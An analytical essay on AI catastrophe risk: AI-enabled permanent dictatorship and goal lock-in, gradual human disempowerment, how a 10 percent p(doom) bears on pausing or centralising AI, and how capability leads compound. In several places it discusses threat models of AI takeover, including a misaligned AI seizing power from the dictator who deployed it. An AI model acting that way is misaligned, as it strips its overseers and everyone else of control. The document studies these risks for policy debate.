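Voting among copies doesn't help if they all share a flaw, because they then vote for the same mistake. An AI that governs for centuries also has to keep learning about the world, which might gradually change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several safeguards against this. For any difficult decision, the regime could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgement. It could also have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. As a last resort, it could ban any research or philosophy that might lead its AIs to question their goals, or stop technological progress altogether.

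They are confident that a regime could preserve its goals as information and defend itself once it was dominant. They are less sure that it could build AI that shares those goals and never drifts from them. This problem is somewhat easier than the usual alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant regime could test it for as long as it liked. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens, but admit they can't identify every possible source of drift.

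In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could matter more than any other. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy", backed by some informal notes from Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied the missing detail, but its design is still theoretical, and real rulers make mistakes. However, a regime wouldn't have to get everything right at the start. It could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to work out how to last for centuries.

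The argument that a dictatorship could be permanent depends on the regime having uncontested military and economic dominance, or on most of the world's powers agreeing to set it up. Neither condition would hold under a balance of power. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A dictator with strong, free neighbours has to worry about both military defeat and supporters losing faith. But even under a balance of power, governments that don't trust one another might jointly build an AI to enforce a compromise between them, and that compromise could be just as hard to undo as a dictatorship.

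Another objection is that the dictator might not remain in charge. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily also use humans to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. If this is right, the dictatorship may be brief, but other people would not necessarily regain their power.

Alexander argues that a secure dictator would have little reason to be brutal. If he is right, the outcome might be less terrible, but it could still be permanent. Rulers can also be cruel for reasons other than sadism. For example, one who sincerely wanted everyone to follow one religion forever could do great harm. Barak has a more basic objection, because he considers a future under a small unelected group bad even if everyone in it is well off.

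Alexander also expects that most people will eventually live too far away in space for the dictator to reach, because nothing travels faster than light. If so, the dictatorship would not be permanent for most of humanity. But a regime of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would stop anyone from leaving without its permission, and could send loyal AI with those it allowed to go. Settlers would escape its control only if they left before the regime was secure or if the dictator let them go free.

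### Losing power without a coup

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Companies and states also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

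AI could gradually weaken this dependence by doing more and more work better and more cheaply than people can. Most people live mainly on their wages, so their share of income would fall, and with it their influence over what companies produce. Investors would have less reason to pay for universities if machines offered a better return. People might still find something to do, but employers could come to see them as too slow and unreliable to involve in work that machines do at high speed.

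A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a strong interest in keeping them productive. If AI companies pay most of the tax, the government starts to resemble an oil state, which can fund itself without bargaining with its population. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, since countries that educated their people and gave them political power had better armies and richer economies.

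Culture changes too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch and adapts it to hold their attention. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Today voters can restrain companies, and a general strike can restrain a government. Those remedies work because at least one part of society still depends on people and can put pressure on the rest. If companies, governments and the media all come to depend less on people at about the same time, none of them can correct the others. Companies can also spend their profits from AI on getting laws that let them automate further.

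All of this could happen with obedient AIs. Suppose a company's directors tell their AI to cut costs, and it replaces the staff. The directors might have preferred to keep them, but their competitors have already automated. Or suppose a minister asks an AI how to attract investment, and it correctly advises cutting taxes on data centres and spending less on schools. Both AIs do what their users asked, but the overall result could still be one that hardly anybody would have voted for.

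Duvenaud expects politics to go the same way. Candidates will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but whoever wins will find that the country can't risk falling behind. Protest could make things worse. A democracy can tolerate road blockades today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population were free all day and had AI to help them organise, Duvenaud thinks the state would either restrict protest or collapse. The state would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since it would no longer need them to get to work.

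This might be pleasant for a long time. Goods and services would become very cheap, and people could live in luxury on a small share of an enormous economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment, when people can no longer get what they need to live, might come much later. Duvenaud imagines a family living on an acre of land after the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy is scarce again. The same acre could be used to run millions of virtual beings, and the rest of society might come to see the family as criminally selfish. By then people couldn't strike, and an automated security force would make revolt hopeless. Their best chance to change course, if they ever had one, would have been during the comfortable period, when they had little reason to.

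### What Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent means

Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total, 70 to 80 percent by 2100. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed and the forces driving civilisation won't produce anything valuable, even if people are still alive.

This estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose some power, and then alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. He thinks even ordinary safety research, on keeping AI systems under control, still gets far too little investment.

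Most of Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent p(doom) also depends on a value judgement. He expects unrestrained competition to replace humans with beings that care about growth and little else. If he thought a dynamic world full of such beings was good in itself, his p(doom) would be only 5 or 10 percent. That smaller figure is the chance that a single dominant power takes permanent control and gets its values mostly wrong, which is close to the lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

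### Would anyone notice and stop it?

A common reply is that the humans who own the AI would see what was happening and change course. If AI systems are honest with their owners, the law doesn't let AIs own property, and no great war breaks out, then people still legally own capital and can tell their AIs to behave differently. Politicians can change bad laws, and everyone can stop watching things that harm them. People who make this reply accept that companies and states will need human labour less, but they don't think humans would therefore lose control of those institutions.

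*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials once other people's work has no economic value. But it finds little argument that the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies would also lose power unless their AI was misaligned. On this view, the process ends in a human oligarchy. Having humans still in charge makes a large difference to what happens in the rest of the universe, but perhaps little to the several billion people outside the oligarchy.

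Owners who see the problem may still be unable to fix it, because an owner who told an AI to put human interests ahead of profit could fall behind competitors, just as an AI company does if it stops development alone. Duvenaud adds that ownership has failed to protect people before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings who had once owned everything became figureheads.

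That comparison supports both sides. The aristocrats lost their dominance, but most kept their houses and lived comfortably, which is roughly what people who trust in property rights expect for humanity. Duvenaud concedes that this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of his story. Keeping humans alive would cost such a rich economy very little, and he has no decisive argument that humans couldn't collect a small rent forever. But he claims they would be very vulnerable.

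Barak thinks voters would prevent a permanent underclass as long as democracy lasts. In his view, a government whose voters were mostly suffering would have to respond, and economic growth would give it the money to do so. He rejects the premise that people would lose their political power along with their jobs. But he notes that many people doubt democracy will last, and Duvenaud's argument is largely about why it might not.

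Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as a passive onlooker, including feedback that makes the drift worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it. Disruptive technological change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. The people AI displaces now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on its use. Countries also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb the shock, while China's government can control how AI is deployed. Jedlička therefore thinks a single, global and permanent disempowerment is unlikely, and expects futures that diverge and sometimes reverse.

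This is a good argument against a smooth slide that nobody resists, but a less convincing one that people would win. The Luddites lost, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve the most early on, before the harm is obvious to everyone. If it comes late, it may bring about the repression that Duvenaud predicts.

Differences between countries would protect people only if a country that kept them in charge could survive alongside those that didn't. Duvenaud argues that competition would put such a country at a disadvantage. A balance of power among several strong, independent states is the best protection against one permanent dictatorship, but Duvenaud expects the rivalry between them to make each government need its own people less.

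## What a 10 percent risk implies for continuing, slowing or stopping

In his 2024 interview with Vitalik Buterin for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin explained why he found a risk of about 10 percent inconvenient. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, he said, the benefits of AI would far outweigh it and developers should go as fast as they could. A risk of 1 in 2 would be completely crazy, and the world would have to make some massive change. Between 1 and 10 percent, he found it really unclear whether the benefits justified the risk.

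Buterin felt the same pressure and compared it to COVID-19. Nobody would have cared about a disease no worse than flu. He thought that if COVID had killed 45 percent of the people it infected, everyone would have agreed to close everything down in January and February 2020, and humanity would probably have beaten it. The real disease fell in between, so people argued about which of the two it resembled. Wiblin thought the response had perhaps gone too far but might have been right for a disease two or three times as deadly.

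Buterin had lowered his estimate from 10 percent partly because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. Later progress has weakened that reason, but many people still give figures near 10 percent and still face Wiblin's difficulty. Buterin advised people to stop thinking of COVID as a one-dimensional problem. To decide whether to close schools, a government needs to know not only the fatality rate but also how many infections closing them would prevent and what the children would lose.

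### What the total can and cannot settle

A p(doom) usually describes one path. To choose between continuing, slowing and stopping, a person needs an estimate of the risk on each path, and some idea of what each would cost and bring. The simplest way to combine them is to count a catastrophe as worth nothing and pick the strategy with the highest value of

(1 − p) × V

where p is the chance of catastrophe under that strategy and V is how good the future will be if it doesn't happen.

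Under this formula, completely removing a 10 percent risk would justify giving up at most 10 percent of the value of the future. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.1 percent, so almost any serious slowdown would sacrifice too much. For a risk of 1 in 2, the limit is half the value of the future, which is enough to justify nearly any measure that worked. At 10 percent, some plausible measures fall below the limit and others exceed it, which is why Wiblin found the number so inconvenient.

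The ceiling doesn't show how much of the risk a measure would remove. If someone with a p(doom) of 50 percent thinks stopping AI development would leave the risk at 50 percent, they have no reason to stop. Even at a p(doom) of 2 percent, a person should take any step that halves the risk and has little downside. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team that its company rushes. That difference is as large as the chance he gives that the first AIs people can't stop will want to eliminate humanity.

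Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 10 percent and still have good reasons to do opposite things. The next three calculations show how, using illustrative numbers rather than forecasts.

### A danger that passes and a danger that returns

Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the coming decade is 10 percent. If the danger comes only once, when superintelligent AI first appears, a world that gets through it is safe and the total risk is 10 percent. If the same risk returns every decade, and surviving one decade doesn't make the next any safer, the chance of a catastrophe within five decades is

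1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 percent.

A constant 10 percent risk of catastrophe per decade adds up to a 65 percent risk over a century. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves each decade, the total never goes above 19 percent.

Nick Bostrom distinguished these two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). A step risk, which Toby Ord calls a transition risk, comes from passing through a change. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it grows with the time spent there. The danger that the first superintelligent AI turns out to be misaligned is mostly a transition risk. The dangers of war between countries with AI weapons and of somebody using AI to stage a coup are mostly state risks.

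Holding steady before a risky transition helps if people use the extra time to prepare, but holding steady in a dangerous state only adds risk unless something else is making the state safer. A balance of power that lasted fifty years with a 10 percent risk in each decade would be more dangerous than a single transition with a 30 percent risk. Defenders of such a balance therefore have to explain why the risk would shrink while it lasts.

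### What a pause would have to achieve

A pause in AI development also leaves the world in a dangerous state for longer, because humanity could destroy itself in some other way before it builds the AI that might have saved it. The invented figures that Alexander uses for a 30-year pause are a 5 percent chance that people destroy themselves with bioweapons, 5 percent with nuclear weapons and 5 percent through some kind of social decline. If the three dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is

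1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 14.3 percent.

This comes to about 0.5 percent a year, or 2.5 percent over five years.

The calculation depends on what would happen to these dangers without a pause. The assumption least favourable to pausing is that there would be none, because successful AI would end them at once. A pause then improves humanity's chance of survival only if

(1 − b) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

where p is the risk from AI without a pause, q is the risk from AI after the pause, and b is the risk from everything else while the pause lasts.

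With an AI risk of 10 percent, a 30-year pause can't pass this test. Even if it made AI perfectly safe, the total risk would rise from 10 percent to 14.3 percent. A five-year pause at the same yearly rate of risk passes if it brings the AI risk below about 7.7 percent. With an AI risk of 20 percent, a 30-year pause can pass, but only if it cuts that risk by about two-thirds, to below about 6.7 percent.

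It is unlikely that AI would end every other danger overnight. If bioweapons and nuclear weapons are just as dangerous after successful AI as before, the world runs those risks over the next 30 years whether it pauses or not. They cancel out, and any reduction in the AI risk makes the pause worthwhile. If successful AI would halve the yearly risk, the answer lies in between:

| AI risk without a pause | Length of pause | If AI would end the other dangers, AI risk must fall below | If AI would halve them | If AI would not change them |
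|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | Impossible | 2.8% | 10% |
| 10% | 5 years | 7.7% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 30 years | 6.7% | 13.6% | 20% |
| 20% | 5 years | 17.9% | 19.0% | 20% |

AI might also make the other dangers worse, for example by helping more people design bioweapons. In that case, a pause could be worthwhile even if it didn't make AI itself safer.

Alexander still favours a pause, partly because it might lower the chance of non-existential catastrophes, such as a dictatorship. A pause also might not last 30 years, and he calls pauses of around five years "no-brainers". The table supports him on short pauses. Starting from his 20 percent, a five-year pause has to lower the AI risk by only a couple of percentage points, even if AI would have ended every other danger. On the same assumption, a 30-year pause has to lower it by more than 13 points, which is a large reduction to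 expect if, as he thinks, a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

However, he imagines a good pause as a slowdown, in which development continues at an agreed rate and researchers test each generation of AI thoroughly before release. He thinks this could give people an extra 20 to 50 years, though if things went well, they could end the slowdown as soon as another year no longer made AI much safer.

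In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also weighs a background risk that accumulates over time against a one-time risk from launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the safety gained by waiting longer equals the background risk of waiting. If the background risk is 0.5 percent a year and the AI risk is near 10 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the AI risk by at least about half a percentage point. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that it would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival to accept even more.

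### How the 10 percent divides

Two people who agree about pauses can still disagree about who should control AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin took equally seriously the fear that AI kills everyone and the fear that it creates a totalitarian world government, which he said was many people's biggest fear. He thinks that giving all the power to one strong organisation, an obvious remedy for the first fear, would create "the most powerful Big Brother", from which nobody could escape.

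Suppose a 10 percent risk consists of an 8 percent chance of AI takeover and a 2 percent chance of permanent dictatorship. Suppose centralising control of AI halves the chance of takeover, because a single project with no rivals to race can take more care, but doubles the chance of dictatorship. The total risk would fall to 8 percent. Suppose spreading control instead multiplies the chance of takeover by 1.5, because more developers make more mistakes, but halves the chance of dictatorship, because no one can overpower everyone else. The total would rise to 13 percent.

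If the 10 percent instead consists of 2 points of takeover risk and 8 points of dictatorship risk, centralising raises the total to 17 percent and spreading power lowers it to 7 percent.

| Where the 10 percent comes from | Leave power as it is | Centralise control | Spread power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 takeover, 2 dictatorship | 10% | 4 + 4 = 8% | 12 + 1 = 13% |
| 6 takeover, 4 dictatorship | 10% | 3 + 8 = 11% | 9 + 2 = 11% |
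| 2 takeover, 8 dictatorship | 10% | 1 + 16 = 17% | 3 + 4 = 7% |

In the middle row, both changes make things worse, so the best choice is to leave power where it is. With these multipliers, that holds whenever dictatorship accounts for between a third and a half of the total. The case for keeping the present distribution of power therefore applies to people who fear takeover and dictatorship to a roughly similar degree. Someone worried almost entirely about one of them should want a change. Nobody has measured the multipliers, and different values would move these boundaries.

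The table also treats extinction and permanent dictatorship as equally bad. Alexander might disagree, since he expects most secure dictators to be fairly mild. If a permanent dictatorship is only a tenth as bad as extinction, centralising becomes the best choice even in the bottom row, because the 8 points of dictatorship risk count for less than one point of extinction risk. Someone who shares Boaz Barak's objection to rule by any small unelected group would weigh the outcomes very differently. People can agree on p(doom) and how it divides between the two outcomes but still favour opposite strategies because they value those outcomes differently.

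### How much risk economic growth is worth

The calculations so far count only catastrophes and leave out what people would gain if AI went well, which is the main reason for building it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth and longer lives.

His first model assumes that running advanced AI makes consumption grow by g a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. People should keep running it until

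v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level c. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v increases, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year at an extinction risk of 1 percent a year. Then g/δ is 10, and people should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People should then stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people should stop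 after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

The result is also very sensitive to the risk. If δ is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so people should never start, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

His second model avoids having to guess the risk. It assumes a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI, and works out the highest risk worth taking:

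δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Here U is the welfare of everyone alive now and later, with the future discounted. When γ is 2, the formula for U is short enough to work through by hand. With today's consumption set at 1, it is

U = 7/d − 1/(d + g)

where g is the growth rate and d is the rate at which future welfare loses weight, partly through impatience and partly because people die. Jones sets d at 2 percent, half of it from deaths. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and U is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, growth is 10 percent and U is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

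Even infinite consumption would raise U only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. But if medical advances from AI also halve the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, d falls to 1.5 percent, U rises to 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both concern whether people are alive, whereas additional consumption soon matters little.

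| Highest extinction risk worth taking | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In this table, if γ is 2 or more, a 10 percent risk is too high to accept for any amount of wealth, but well worth accepting for a doubled lifespan. Two people with the same p(doom) and the same attitude to money could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead simply because only one of them expects AI to cure ageing.

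Jones also points out that someone with very little has more to gain from growth and might reasonably accept a gamble that a rich person would refuse. The people who decide how fast to build AI are mostly rich, so by this reasoning they should be more cautious than many of the people they are deciding for.

The model has important gaps, several of which Jones lists himself. It compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and leaves out waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the code. In the corrected version, some pauses are worthwhile for certain parameter values. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they would accept less risk. The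 model also leaves out the risk of dictatorship.

Stopping is also not the only way to respond to a risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what it would be worth paying to make it safer. Like Buterin, he starts from COVID. The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. The best share of output to spend, s, follows from

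s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the extinction risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180, and η is how much the risk falls, in percent, when spending rises by 1 percent. With a low guess of 0.01 for η and a risk of 1 percent, the result is 1.8 percent of output.

Jones's fuller model assumes a 1 percent risk over a decade, half of which money could remove, and that spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. When Jones varies the risk from 0 to 10 percent, along with the other assumptions, the best share averages 20.7 percent. In about 13 percent of these simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or money does almost nothing to reduce it.

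With a 10 percent risk and everything else unchanged, the same model puts spending on AI safety at about 40 percent of output. Nobody knows how to spend that much usefully, and the figure depends heavily on how effective the spending would be, which is largely a guess. But the result suggests that someone who would not stop AI development over a 10 percent risk should still want far more done about that risk than is being done now. Jones places no value on future generations in these calculations. He notes that AI companies impose risks on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

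### The cost of waiting for people alive today

If longer lives justify so much risk, delaying AI also loses lives. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to a choice facing a patient with severe heart disease, who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

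He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch with a risk p of killing everyone increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. The size of the medical gain drives this result. If superintelligence would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit is 33 percent.

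A 10 percent risk is far below either limit, but people can also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. The best delay is then

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. For safety work that removes a fraction f of the risk each year, r = −ln(1 − f). The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence, 1 in 40, and m₁ afterwards, 1 in 1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

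For a risk of 10 percent, the formula implies that people should launch at once if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, and wait about a year and seven months if it halves the risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 20 percent a year, which means from 10 percent to below about 8 percent in the first year. An average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of delay, so that year has to remove a bit more than 2 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile.

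This result also depends on the assumption that people would have 1,400 years left after a successful launch. If they would have only 60, and safety work reduced the risk by 10 percent a year, the best delay would be about four years and three months instead of none.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work speeds up for a while once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The best time to pause is therefore after AGI is built but before it is widely deployed. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the present risk is between 5 and 20 percent. If people could speed up development without limit, they should get AGI immediately and then wait between about 4 and 16 months before launching it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is close to the opposite of holding AI capability steady today, since it means reaching AGI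 quickly and pausing only before deployment.

A pause can also change which risks people face. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing AI work towards less scrupulous developers or leaving behind a powerful enforcement system that moves the world towards totalitarianism. Using the earlier split, a pause that cut the chance of takeover from 8 to 4 percent but raised the chance of dictatorship from 2 to 6 percent would leave the total risk at 10 percent.

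The best timing differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so they should generally want it sooner. Giving priority to the worst off, as some ethical theories do, therefore shortens the delay. Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and extra years add little. That view would justify waiting much longer, but he suspects it appeals to people mainly because old age now brings so much illness and loneliness.

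Others strongly disagree with the approach. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds it abhorrent to argue for acceleration in present circumstances. He is 58, an age at which Bostrom's model would favour a relatively early launch, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and expects people to quote it as support for going faster anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, and that he sees it as one part of a more complicated view that people have to examine piece by piece.

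His calculation is also a poor guide to whether to keep power in balance. The only risk it includes is extinction, so a dictator who cured ageing and ruled for ever would count as a success unless one assumed that life under him was worse. Like Jones's model, it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people.

### If future generations count

Bostrom's model leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, think this omits nearly everything at stake. If humanity could last another billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth as much, on average, as 10 million years of civilisation. A delay of a few decades would be a tiny loss by comparison. Bostrom acknowledges this, and notes that his own work from 2003 showed how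 even very long delays can be worthwhile from this point of view if they reduce existential risk.

Jones finds the same thing in his model when AI brings wealth but no medical gains. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1/7 × d / (d + 0.02)

where d is again the rate at which future welfare loses weight. At 2 percent a year this gives the 7.1 percent in the table. At 0.1 percent it gives 0.7 percent, and as d approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. Someone who cared about all future people equally would refuse even a very small chance of extinction, no matter how rich the survivors would be.

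If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses, and less discounting raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. A longtermist can answer that people born in the twenty-third century would benefit just as much from an AI built in 2060 as from one built in 2027. If waiting is possible, the medical gains for future generations are no longer a reason to hurry, and only the people who would die in the meantime would be worse off because of the delay.

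But waiting is also risky for longtermists, since humanity might destroy itself in the meantime. They care about the total chance of survival, which the pause table measures. With Alexander's invented figures, a year of delay loses 0.5 percent of the future, so it has to lower the AI risk by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. For people who care only about those now alive, the reduction has to be more than 2 points in Bostrom's model. A longtermist should therefore be willing to wait even if safety progresses much more slowly, but would still reject a 30-year pause at a 10 percent risk if successful AI would have ended all the other dangers.

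The longtermist argument also assumes that humanity has a long future to protect. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every decade, humanity would survive about nine more decades on average, and removing all of this decade's risk would add one more. If the danger instead ends after this decade and civilisation then lasts a million years, removing that 10 percent risk adds 100,000 years on average. The huge value that longtermists place on safety therefore depends on the present being an unusually dangerous time that will soon pass, and Thorstad thinks this is unlikely.

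Commenters on Thorstad's post reply that a constant high risk would be just as strange. Humanity's long history shows that the risk was low in the past, and few known dangers stay so high for long. A larger population spread over many places should also be harder to wipe out, and richer societies can spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that gradual improvement may not be enough, because humanity doesn't have any real chance of lasting indefinitely unless the risk keeps falling forever, and falls fast enough.

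A lasting balance of power would have to meet the same standard. Even if rival powers kept the risk as low as 1 percent a decade, civilisation would last only about another thousand years on average. A longtermist would value the balance mainly because it gave people time to find something safer.

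## Whether power would shift smoothly enough for rivals to keep pace

A balance of power can gain time only while rivals stay close enough to restrain one another. Vitalik Buterin doubts that they would. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asked whether AI developers would be like horses that "roughly stay within sight of each other in the race". He doubts this because if a more capable AI also improves faster, the leader pulls further ahead.

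### How a small lead grows

Suppose one developer has a capability of 1.10 and its rival has 1.00, and power is proportional to capability. If each grows in proportion to what it already has,

dC/dt = gC

then both multiply by the same factor over any period. The leader is 10 percent ahead at the start and 10 percent ahead a century later.

Now suppose AI does the research that improves AI, so that a developer with twice the capability also grows at twice the percentage rate. Then

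dC/dt = gC²

and capability at time t is

C(t) = C₀ / (1 − gC₀t)

where C₀ is the starting level. With g = 0.5, the lead widens slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 6.29 | 4.00 | 1.57 |
| 1.8 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The follower ends up far behind in capability, but it never falls further behind in time. It needs 0.18 units of time to reach the leader's starting level, and it is still 0.18 units behind when the capability ratio is 11. By then, the leader can achieve much more in that interval. A rival three months behind may therefore be in a close race or a hopeless one, depending on how fast AI is improving.

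*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes a similar case from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A project with a six-month lead takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover point, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. It then finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. If the same process took ten years, a rival six months behind would reach the crossover two years before the leader finished.

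Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, in which a discovery multiplies the leader's capability by 100 and immediately makes it 110 times as strong as its rival. He thinks such a leap could come from extra computing power, nanotechnology or a better algorithm.

Many people in AI policy hold some version of the view that once AI can do most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this the dominance doctrine.

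### What could hold a leader back

The second equation makes the leader's capability infinite at t = 1.82, so it must stop describing reality before then. Whether it describes the early stages depends on how strongly capability feeds back into growth. In the more general form

dC/dt = gCᵖ

a lead stays constant when p is 1, widens when p is larger and shrinks when p is smaller. With p = 0.5 and g = 0.5, a 10 percent lead is down to about 3 percent by t = 10. The disagreement over smoothness is therefore partly about whether doubling an AI's capability more than doubles the speed at which it improves.

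There are good reasons to think the leader in the table might not pull away within a few weeks. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. They also have to test their ideas on computer chips, and a cleverer AI doesn't immediately have more chips. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could also speed up the design and manufacture of chips. That seems plausible over several years, but nobody can build a new chip factory in a few weeks.

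The equations also assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that it copies enough to close a share k of the remaining gap in each unit of time:

dF/dt = gF² + k(L − F)

where L and F are the two capabilities. The ratio between them then narrows as long as k is greater than gF, the rate at which the follower would grow by its own efforts. With g = 0.5 and k = 1, the follower gains ground until its capability reaches 2, and after that it loses ground. Copying would thus keep rivals close at first and stop being enough once AI improves itself faster than anyone can copy it.

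AI companies behave as though copying matters. When OpenAI published a record of its models' progress in November 2026, its chief scientist acknowledged that this would help competitors see more clearly where the company stood. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, thought that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Theft could close a gap even faster than imitation, because a rival that steals a finished model catches up in one step. But the rival would also need enough chips to run the model on the same scale, and would fall behind again once the victim trained a better one.

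A lead in AI capability takes time to become power. A country whose AI designs a better drone still has to build the drones, and armies and companies often take years to adopt new tools. That delay gives a rival time to catch up in capability before the leader can use its advantage. It gives less protection against attacks that need only software, such as disabling an opponent's computer networks.

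### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

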